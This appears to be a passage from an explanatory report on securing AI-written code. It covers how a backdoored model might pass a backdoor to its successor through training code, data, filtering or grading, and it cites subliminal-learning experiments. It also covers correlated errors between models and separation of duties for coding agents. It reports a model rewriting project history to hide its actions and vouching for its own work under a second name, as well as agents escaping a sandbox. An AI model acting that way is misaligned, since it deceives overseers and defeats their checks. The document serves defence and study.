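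Faster progress leaves less time to examine one model before it starts work on the next. But whether a model can pass on a backdoor depends less on how much of the work it does than on which tasks it does. A model that led only 1% of the research could still pass one on if that 1% included writing the training data.

| What the old model does | How a backdoor could reach the new model | Evidence |
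|---|---|---|
| Writes training code | The code adds poisoned examples or edits the weights | Plausible |
| Writes training data | Data about something else carries traces of the backdoor | Demonstrated in experiments, mainly between models with the same base |
| Filters training data | The filter keeps examples that favour the backdoor | Plausible |
| Grades answers | Flawed code gets high marks | Plausible, and demonstrated for a simple preference with very detailed grading |
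| Does any of these in every generation | The backdoor renews itself, like Thompson's | Speculation |

### Training code

A coding agent that works on training code could insert a few lines that add poisoned examples to the data or change some weights at the end of training. Small changes can be enough. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor needed 15 poisoned examples, and Papailiopoulos changed about ten neurons. People did the tampering in those experiments, and nobody seems to have shown a backdoored model doing the same to its successor.

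Unlike Thompson's additions, the extra lines would have to exist somewhere when training ran. A developer could therefore keep an exact copy of the code that ran and compare it with the version people had approved. This check would be reliable only if the agent couldn't edit the copy to hide its actions. During testing, Claude Mythos 5 rewrote a project's history to hide what it had done.

Anthropic also screens what its agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at a time on its main internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated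 review. People see about 50 of those. If a Claude model does the screening, though, the agent and the monitor could share a backdoor.

### Training data with no visible trace

*Distillation* trains one model, the *student*, on the output of another, the *teacher*. Developers use it to pass on useful skills, but Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that it can pass on other traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. They told a teacher that it was obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. The numbers contained no mention of cats, yet students trained on them sometimes began to name cats as their favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this *subliminal learning*, and the effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models.

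It works best when teacher and student share a *base model*, meaning that both started from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theoretical reason that Cloud and colleagues gave, which a simplified version makes easier to see. Suppose a small change d in the weights gave the teacher its preference for cats, and let the matrix J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. When the two models continue the same numbers, their outputs differ by about Jd. A training step that narrows this gap moves the student's weights by a small multiple of JᵀJd. The part of that movement in the direction of d is proportional to

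dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

Because a square can't be negative, copying the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the change that produced the preference, or at worst does not move it away. This reasoning would not apply if the student started from different weights, because a change that produces a preference for cats in one model might not do so in the other.

A backdoor is harder to pass on than a favourite animal, because the student has to pick up both the behaviour and its trigger. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Owls* (2026) with a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They trained teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They then trained students on about 90,000 number sequences containing no names or French.

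The teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with a woman's name, and the three students on 23.5% (range 15.0% to 38.8%). Neither group did so on prompts with a man's name or no name. With women's names that the teacher had not seen in training, the students' average was 20.2%, so they had learned something more general than a list of names.

The experiment's setup made this easier. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest next tokens, not just the token it chose. The researchers also trained only part of each model and kept the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher. A student that learned from ordinary output needed 50 times as many sequences, and its rate reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training.

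Dubiński and colleagues found a larger effect in an agent task. They altered a model so that it cheated at a chess game it could not win honestly, for example by overwriting the board. Student models trained on number sequences it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The researchers describe their results as proof that such transfer can happen, but do not claim to know how often it would happen in commercial training.

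Removing suspicious examples would not help a developer here, because no single sequence looks wrong. A compromised model that filters the data could make things worse. The researchers chose the most characteristic sequences by comparing each one's likelihood under the altered teacher and the original model. The filter might be able to make a similar selection, and everything it kept would look normal.

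### When the successor has a different base

A developer can build a successor by training an existing base model further or by pretraining a new one. A new base seems to offer some protection. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, and Qwen students picked up the skill from its answers to unrelated questions. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron model did not pick it up from the same teacher, although it could learn to count letters when the researchers taught it directly.

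Other experiments found weak transfer between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on a million number sequences generated by a Qwen model that preferred cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

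Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with much smaller models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student. When the two had different designs, 14% did. Among those students, the preference typically rose by 35.3 percentage points when the models were the same and by 2.5 points when their designs differed.

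The gap may exist because a trait works like a push in one direction inside the model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds that part of this direction is specific to each model, so numbers that pass the trait on well to one model pass it on less well to another.

The effect also varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found it nearly absent in one of the three models it tested. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. But Tang and colleagues also got transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

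Relying too much on a new base would be a mistake, because most of these negative results come from experiments with numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which natural language carried traits from one model family to another. A real successor would learn from a great deal of natural language, and also from code, which might behave like numbers or like natural language in this respect.

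Subliminal transfer by itself would probably fade over several generations. The students in the French experiment kept about a quarter of their teachers' rate (23.5% compared with 95.5%). If each later generation also kept a quarter, the rate would be about 6% in the second and 1.4% in the third. Nobody has tested this, and repeated training might weaken the trait faster or slower. Thompson's additions, by contrast, stayed complete in every new compiler because the old compiler inserted them again. A model would have to do something similar to keep a backdoor at full strength, such as adding new poisoned examples each time, and nobody has demonstrated that.

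### Grading the next model

In reinforcement learning, the rewards may come from another model. Suppose the payment company's provider uses a backdoored model to grade its successor's code. If the trigger were present, the grader could give full marks to refund code without an ownership check. The grader can reward only code that the successor writes, but models often leave out such checks anyway, so it would have many chances to reward the omission. The trigger would also have to appear in the training tasks, which is less likely if it is the name of one customer's internal project.

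Tang and colleagues come closest to testing this. In part of their study, the student wrote all the text itself, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every next token. The student still came to share the teacher's favourite animal, although the researchers had removed text that mentioned it. A few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts.

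The student got a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, which is much more detailed than the single pass-or-fail mark that ordinary grading gives a whole program. The result matters for developers that use such detailed feedback, which Tang and colleagues say is becoming more common. It is only weak evidence about a grader that gives each program a single score.

### Why Wheeler's test does not work on models

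To copy Wheeler's test, a developer would repeat the whole training process with an unrelated model in place of the suspect one, repeat it again with the resulting model, and compare the final weights with the successor's. The first difficulty is that large training runs don't normally give identical weights twice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. In a common number format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 comes to 1. When thousands of processors share the work, the order can vary from run to run, and later training can magnify the tiny differences this causes.

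Developers could probably remove much of this variation by fixing the order, though this would be slower. The comparison would still fail, because the two teachers would write different training data. Two correct compilers given the same source must produce programs that behave alike, because the rules of the programming language define what the program should do, but no rules determine which example a teacher should write or exactly what mark an answer deserves. Two sound teachers would therefore produce different successors, so a mismatch would not show whether there had been tampering.

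The second compiler can also be slow and primitive, because it only has to translate one program correctly. But an old or weak model would be a poor teacher for a new one, even if it were trustworthy.

A developer could instead save the exact code, data and grades from a training run and repeat the run under tightly controlled conditions. If the weights matched, the developer would know that nobody had altered them after training, which would help against an insider. But the check would miss any backdoor that came from the saved data, because it would appear in both copies. Thompson's compiler passes the first step of Wheeler's procedure for a similar reason. After a successful compiler test, people can at least look for the attack in the source code, whereas reading the number sequences that taught a model to answer women in French would not have revealed their effect.

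### Comparing behaviour instead of files

A weaker test could compare the successors' behavior. Dubiński and colleagues ran a version of it in the letter-counting experiment. They trained one student on the counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and a control student on the original model's answers to the same questions. The counting teacher's student counted correctly 44.1% of the time, and the control 26.6%. Their training was otherwise the same, so the difference must have come from the teacher.

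A provider worried about its current model may not have a clean copy to compare it with, but it could use a model of a different *lineage*, one with a separate base, training data and teachers. It could train one trial successor on data from each model and have both successors build several hundred refund services. Successors of uncompromised teachers will also differ from one another, so the provider would need several such teachers for comparison. If trial successors from five unrelated teachers left out the ownership check 40% to 50% of the time, a rate of 48% with the suspect teacher would be little evidence of compromise, but a rate of 90% would need explaining.

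The trial successors should start from the same weights as the real successor. A small model with a different base would need less compute, but the trials could then miss the traits that pass most easily between models with a shared base.

Wheeler accepts that compiler tests may sometimes need an inexact comparison, but thinks it extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when an attacker may be involved. This is much harder with models, because a compiler test has one relevant input, the source code, while a model has to be tested on a vast range of prompts that may never include the trigger. Agreement between two models is also less reassuring than agreement between two compilers. Wheeler describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by different people to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. He argues that this hardly affects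 his test, because two compilers are very unlikely to contain the same self-copying attack by accident. But two successor models could easily leave out the same ownership check by accident, and their agreement would then hide a planted flaw.

The provider can also record which model wrote, filtered or graded each part of the training data. If a model turned out to be compromised a year later, the provider could then identify every successor that had learned from it. Replacing only the compromised model would not be enough, as with a pop-up attack. The record would not help the provider detect a backdoor in the first place.

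## Using different models to write and to check

The payment company could ask a model from a different developer to review the refund code. An attacker who had compromised the first model would then have to get the flaw past a reviewer they did not control, and an accidental flaw would get through only if both models missed it. How much this helps depends on how often the two models fail on the same code. Engineers studied that question with human programmers long before code models existed.

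### Separately written programs

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program without consulting one another, and the versions run side by side and vote on each answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. The appeal is that if each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, any two versions will fail together on one input in a million.

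Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the failures are unrelated. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program because a shared set might have removed the same fault from all of them.

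Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together.

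About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so bad habits learned at one university are unlikely to explain them.

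### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They thought the problem was too small, the testing too light and the programming too casual. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, which had found very few identical faults.

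In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had published no failure rates and had not tested for independence. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, since two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, so the programs had little room to differ. A later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities used a method close to UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent.

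The evidence favors Knight and Leveson in this argument, but their claim was narrower than their critics supposed, because they did not say that several versions are useless. In their experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a group of three that voted failed on about 40, a roughly 17-fold reduction. Based on the individual failure rates, voting would have reduced failures more than 600-fold if they had been unrelated.

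### Why hard cases cause shared failures

Programmers who have only the problem in common can still make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

Let h be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer gets a particular case wrong. Two programmers who work separately will both get it wrong with probability h². Averaged over all the cases, the chance that both fail is

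average of h² = (average of h)² + variance of h

The first term on the right is the rate of shared failures expected if the models failed independently. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty adds shared failures.

Suppose 90% of cases are easy and programmers get them wrong 1% of the time, while 10% are hard and programmers get them wrong 41% of the time. The average failure rate is 5%, and independence predicts that two programmers will both fail on 0.25% of cases. They will actually both fail on 1.69%, nearly seven times as many. (In the earlier formula for two checks that both miss a flaw, this is a correlation of about 0.3.)

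Some cases in a refund service are inherently hard to handle, such as two requests arriving at the same moment or a valid login from the wrong shop. Using a second model from another company removes some causes of shared failure, but these cases remain hard for both models.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language. The models came from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

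| In a million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs should fail, if unrelated | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of three programs that vote | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but voting helped much less, apparently because many of the agents' programs contained the same mistake. A vote among three programs can fail only if at least two of them fail on the same input, which could happen on only 429 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Judging by the published averages, the others each failed on about 416 of those 429 inputs.

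Changing the programming language made little difference. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Since there were only 429 in total, programs in all three languages must have failed on almost the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, thought that none of the common faults they found came from ambiguity. It is hard to say who is right, because when a reader misses a subtle requirement, the fault could lie with the text or the reader. Either way, the payment company could avoid some shared mistakes by stating in its request that a shop may refund only its own orders.

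*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test than a single missile program, using 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When one model wrote every program in the group, the figure fell below 30%.

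Five programs voting together were fully correct 91% of the time, compared with 88% for one program. If the programs had failed independently, this would have been roughly 95%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. So using different models helps, but the company would get less than half the benefit it might expect.

### How alike the models are

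*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

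This measure matters most when models vote, because two matching wrong answers can outvote a right one. It is less informative about code review because it covers only cases where both models failed, and the payment company needs to know how often the second model catches what the first one missed.

Kim and colleagues also looked at what makes two models agree. On the first leaderboard, being from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points to the agreement between models of similar accuracy. On the second it added 6.6 points, and a shared architecture (the basic design of the network) added 7.6. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes even when they came from different companies.

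Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each one only with models from other developers. They adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. In its simplest form the adjustment is

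similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

so two such models that agreed on 91% of questions would score (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure also takes account of how confident each model was and which wrong answer it preferred.

When models marked one another's written answers, they were more generous to models that resembled them. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). If models behave the same way when they review code, a second model could be lenient towards the first even though another company made it.

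Both of these studies used models that are now old, and a more recent paper does not settle whether the trend has continued. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered about 50% would also appear to make almost identical errors, so the 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are.

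More direct evidence about security flaws comes from DryRun Security, which sells code-review software. It had Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini each build the same two applications. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability. In both applications, all three agents failed to restrict who could do what, which is the same type of mistake as the missing ownership check. In one application, a game, all three also built a login check but didn't apply it to one kind of connection.

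DryRun checked the code with its own tool, and two applications are a small sample. The test also covered only how models write code, not how they review it. The earlier experiments on self-review showed that models can often recognise flaws they would have written, so a second model that would have left out the ownership check might still notice that it was missing.

### Song's test of a second reviewer

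*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review directly on 30 pieces of work in Korean, ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of them and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Claude and three other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, reviewed the work under ten sets of conditions, in 900 sessions.

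Two reviews usually find more problems than one, whichever models do them, so the most useful comparison is between pairs of reviews. The reviewers in each of these pairs saw only the finished work, not the conversation that produced it.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
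| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

(One GPT-5.4 session failed, so the last two rows leave out the five errors in that piece of work.)

Adding a GPT-5.4 review instead of a second Claude review raised the share found by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22). But the mixed pair beat two GPT-5.4 reviews by only 4.1 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). The improvement could therefore have come mostly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from being a different model. Testing this properly would require GPT-5.4 to write some of the work too, so that each model could review both its own output and the other's.

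The two models found some different errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85, compared with about 96 if their results had been unrelated.

The results for code were less favourable to the outside model. GPT-5.4 found 40.0% of the planted errors when it also saw the original request, and Claude found 36.7% without seeing the request. But 46.9% of Claude's objections matched a planted error, compared with 35.6% of GPT-5.4's. Some of the other objections may have been correct, because objections to real mistakes that Song had not planted counted as false alarms.

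A weak outsider did worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, found 20.0% of all the errors in an average review. Claude found 28.3% even when it reviewed in the same conversation that had produced the work. (Song found no significant benefit from starting a new conversation, unlike the study of self-attribution described earlier.)

These results are provisional. Song worked alone, and the paper does not seem to have been formally peer reviewed, though a public review of the first version prompted some additions. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can check that they match what the model wrote. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings already appeared word for word in a script that created the files. The share the mixed pairs found also varied between runs, from 44.7% to 56.7%.

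The program that matched findings to the planted errors may have favoured GPT-5.4, because it searched for Korean keywords and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. It could also give credit for naming the right line without identifying the error.

Finally, Claude knowingly inserted the errors on request, so Song's experiment provides little evidence about the blind spots that make self-review weak, and none about a model with a backdoor. An outside reviewer might be more useful in those cases than it was here, but nobody has shown this.

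### What makes two models different

The studies suggest that different brand names are a poor guide to whether two models are independent. In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra, a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A company that used one to check the other would have had very little independent checking.

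The payment company should instead compare the models' lineages, together with the systems that deliver them.

| What two models may share | What could affect both | What a customer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A dishonest employee, a stolen account or the same training choices | Usually clear, though resellers can obscure it |
| Base model | A backdoor or gap in knowledge that predates later training | Often public for open-weight models, rarely for closed ones |
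| Training data | Poisoned web pages or a popular misconception | Very little, and some overlap is likely |
| Teacher models | Mistakes or hidden traits in generated examples and grades | Very little |
| Hosting | An intruder who can edit stored weights, or an outage | Partly, by asking the supplier |
| Harness or gateway | Altered instructions or answers | Almost everything, if the company runs its own |

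Two versions of Claude share at least the first row. An independent developer's model may still share a teacher with Claude if its training included Claude's output. The overlap in the last row is the easiest to remove, because the company can give its reviewer a separate harness and credentials.

The company can also measure how much the models' mistakes overlap, using the same calculation as Nogueira and colleagues. Suppose it collects 400 known flaws, of which the first model misses 120 and the second misses 100. If their misses are unrelated, both models should miss about 30 of the same flaws (120 × 100 ÷ 400), and the second would catch the other 90 that the first missed. If they actually both miss 75, the second catches only 45.

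Two models may miss many of the same flaws because those flaws are hard to see, so a large overlap does not prove a common lineage. A small overlap does not show whether an attacker has compromised both models, because the test is unlikely to include the trigger. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between programs at very low failure rates. The same is true here, because nobody can observe enough pairs of models to measure how often both are compromised. Lineage is the best evidence a customer has about tampering, although it is indirect.

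### The arrangement matters

Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, with no shared causes. Whether the second model makes the company safer depends on what it is allowed to do.

| Arrangement | What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes and approves | That model is compromised | 1% |
| Either model writes, with no check by the other | At least one is compromised | 1.99% |
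| One writes and both must approve | Both are compromised | 0.01% |

The second figure is 1 − 0.99², and the third is 0.01². Buying a second model so that developers can choose their favourite therefore almost doubles a company's exposure. If the company instead requires both models to approve code, an attack would need both to be compromised, which is very unlikely.

The chance that a planted flaw gets through is higher than 0.01%, because an honest reviewer can miss it. If an honest second model catches 40% of the flaws that a compromised writer plants, the chance that the writer is compromised and a given planted flaw passes is about 0.6%, compared with 1% if the writer approved its own work. At these levels, the company would gain much more from a reviewer that catches more flaws than from further reducing the chance that both models are compromised.

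If a tenth of each model's 1% risk of compromise comes from something that affects both, such as a common gateway, the chance that both are compromised rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. But two separate attackers would not necessarily help each other, because the second model's backdoor would have to make it approve the particular flaw that the first model planted.

For a small and critical piece of code, the company could also have each model write its own version. Some older safety systems worked this way. According to Knight and Leveson, the flap controls of the Airbus A310 compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected if they differed, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its programs disagreed. If two balance checks disagreed on a refund, the payment company could hold it until a person had reviewed it. An attacker would then need matching flaws in both versions.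 Both versions would still approve a bad refund if neither checked who owned the order.

### What a second model costs

A second model has to be reasonably good to catch more honest mistakes than a repeat review by the first model. Suppose the first model misses 30% of honest mistakes, and a repeat review catches 22% of those misses, as in the earlier example. A second model whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first model's would catch about 27% of them if it misses half of all honest mistakes, but only 18% if it misses 60%. Even a weak second model is better than a repeat review at catching planted flaws, as explained earlier.

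Every extra supplier also receives the company's code and holds credentials that somebody could steal, as in the attack on Cursor. The company could avoid sending its code to another business by running an open-weight reviewer itself, but it would then have to protect the weights.

The drawback that developers would notice most is false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of sound changes and either can block a merge, 950 sound changes would produce 95 false alarms with one reviewer and about 180 with two, assuming the two reviewers' errors are independent. Some would come from differences between the models. By a rough keyword count, 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms in Song's experiment came from the reviewer's knowledge or lack of it. In 136 of these, the reviewer objected to a tool or feature on the grounds that it didn't exist.

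The payment company would do better to treat a serious objection from either model as a reason to stop the merge until someone has investigated, and not to let the model that wrote the code dismiss it. Investigating only the problems that both models report would reduce the noise but miss more flaws. If each model catches 70% of ordinary flaws and their misses are unrelated, acting on either one's warning catches 91%, while waiting for both catches 49%. Requiring both is even riskier against a planted flaw, because a compromised model could block the other's warning by not reporting it.

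## Separating the writer, the reviewer and the repairer

A second model's approval adds little protection if the model that wrote the change can merge it without that approval. The writing model could probably do this in the payment company's original arrangement. OWASP, a non-profit that advises on software security, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers let coding agents act without asking first, so the agents work with the developers' full permissions. If a developer can merge code, release it and switch off the review requirement, the agent on that developer's laptop can too.

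*Separation of duties* means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. At the payment company, no component should be able to both make a change and release it. The company can keep the models it already uses, but each should get only the permissions its job requires.

| Component | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing agent | Read the project and propose changes | Approve, merge or release anything |
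| Reviewing agent | Read the request and the change, and object | Edit code, or approve a merge by itself |
| Scanner | Read the code, attack a test copy and file reports | Edit code or close a report |
| Repair agent | Read reports and propose patches | Merge a patch, or close the report it answers |
| Developers | Approve changes by other people and their agents | Approve changes they wrote or asked an agent to write |
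| Build system | Build and release approved code | Accept code from anywhere else |

Under the rule for developers, someone who asks an agent for a feature counts as partly the author of that feature. A company with only one developer can't follow the rule without outside help.

The build system remains a weak point, because someone who controlled it could alter a change after everyone had approved it. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a draft guide to secure software development from the US standards agency, recommends minimizing direct human access to build services. The company's agents should have no access to them.

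### Identities and credentials

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies including America's CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises giving every agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. A register lists the approved agents and their roles, and the company's systems block any agent that isn't on it. NIST's *Back to the Future* explains that an agent working through a developer's account can impersonate the developer, and that nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted.

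If each agent has its own identity, someone who steals the writing agent's key can propose changes but can't approve them. The register would also have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from vouching for its own work under a second name. But separate identities don't help against a backdoor in the weights if all the agents run on the same model. The Australian guidance recommends approval by several agents for moderately risky actions, and by a person as well for the riskiest, but it doesn't specify that the agents should use different models.

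Credentials should also expire quickly. NIST points out that an ordinary access key works for anyone who holds it, and that people often leave keys in settings files and logs. If the stolen credential for publishing to Cursor's marketplace had expired after a single job, it might have been useless by the time the attacker tried it. Expiry does not stop an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent gets a new credential with every job.

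### Reviewers that can only read

The code under review may contain hidden instructions to the reviewer. If the reviewing agent could edit files, those instructions might cause it to plant a flaw. With read-only access, it can still give a wrong verdict or omit a flaw from its report, but it can't change the refund code directly.

A reviewer without write access may still be able to change the code indirectly. Suppose it comments that an ownership check repeats one made elsewhere and can be removed. If the writing agent treats review comments as instructions, it will delete the check. Security specialists call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which a party with few permissions gets a more powerful component to act for it.

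The company can limit the damage by making each approval apply to one exact version of the code, so that any later edit needs a new review. Otherwise the writing agent could get a harmless version approved and add the flaw afterwards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a similar weakness in systems that check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result.

### Secrets and networks

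The writing agent can work on a test copy of the system with invented orders, so it doesn't need real customer data or payment keys. An attacker who hijacks the agent or steals its session records then finds no live credentials, provided the company has first removed any old ones the agent could come across. Using a test copy doesn't make the agent's code safe, because the code runs with the real keys once the company releases it, and a planted flaw can use them.

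Network limits work in a similar way. NIST recommends separating the systems for development, testing and live service, and allowing only the internet connections that each one needs. The writing agent might be allowed to reach only its model, the project and an internal store of approved packages. An altered extension like the one in Cursor's marketplace could not then contact the attacker's server, and the agent could not load a malicious web page. But the agent could still submit the planted flaw in a pull request, which the limits have to allow. It could also still connect to a compromised gateway, which would be on the permitted list. Developers will ask for exceptions, since the agent can't look up current documentation or fetch a new package.

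The scanner's access also needs to be limited, because its job is to find ways to break in. Official guidance summarised in Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* recommends this for such tools, ideally restricting them to testing or development systems.

DIGIT reports that the NCSC says agents should always run in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, and warns against relying on prompts alone. But ICAEW's *Cyber roundup the risk of falling behind* reports that in 2026 agents in a security test escaped from a sandbox by exploiting a vulnerability in it.

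### Rules the agent cannot change

Many projects keep a file next to the code that lists who must approve changes to each part and which tests must pass. An agent that could edit this file might remove the rule protecting the refund code in the same pull request that weakens that code. The payment company should store the file where no agent can write to it, along with the required tests and the agents' own instruction files.

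Logs need the same protection. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre gives an invented example in which someone asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete them. It also says the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

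These rules can require a person to click "approve" without ensuring that the person reads the code. NIST warns that constant requests train people to agree without thinking, and compares this to attacks that send login prompts until a tired user accepts one. Suppose the payment company's agents produce 120 changes a day and its developers have four hours to approve them, which allows two minutes per change. If only the 12 changes that affect money, logins or ownership need a person's approval, each can have 20 minutes. An attacker who knew this would plant the flaw elsewhere, perhaps in a small shared function that the refund code calls, so the company would have to require a person's approval for changes to such functions too.

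### How good the evidence is

All of this is advice rather than measured results. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives no figures for how many attacks its measures prevent, and it concedes that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent system's security reliably. NIST offers its examples as unranked options to adapt. The NCSC published its sandboxing advice in August 2026 after several incidents with agents, and formal guidance will replace this interim version, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

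The XZ Utils backdoor supports separation of duties, because Jia Tan held the combination of roles that such separation is meant to prevent. But one case can't show how often separation would have stopped such an attacker. The number of actions that Anthropic's monitor blocks is also of limited use here, because it doesn't measure how many would have done harm.

Official advice is also much more cautious than current practice. The Australian guidance says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports that the NCSC considers the risks of AI-generated code "intolerable" for many organisations. A payment company that followed this advice strictly would have people write the code that moves money and let agents work on the rest. The controls described here are for a company that has decided to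 let agents work on that code too.

### Fixed versions and delayed updates

Separation can also apply over time. If the company uses a fixed version of each model and tool, an attacker who alters the next version doesn't reach the company immediately. The company can delay updating in the hope that someone else finds the problem first. Past incidents give a rough idea of how long the company would have had to wait.

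| Incident | How long the bad version was available or undiscovered | Would a week's delay have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024 | 78 minutes | Yes |
| Altered copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, 2026 | About 11 hours | Yes |
| XZ Utils backdoor, 2024 | 34 days | No |
| SolarWinds backdoor, 2020 | Most of a year | No |

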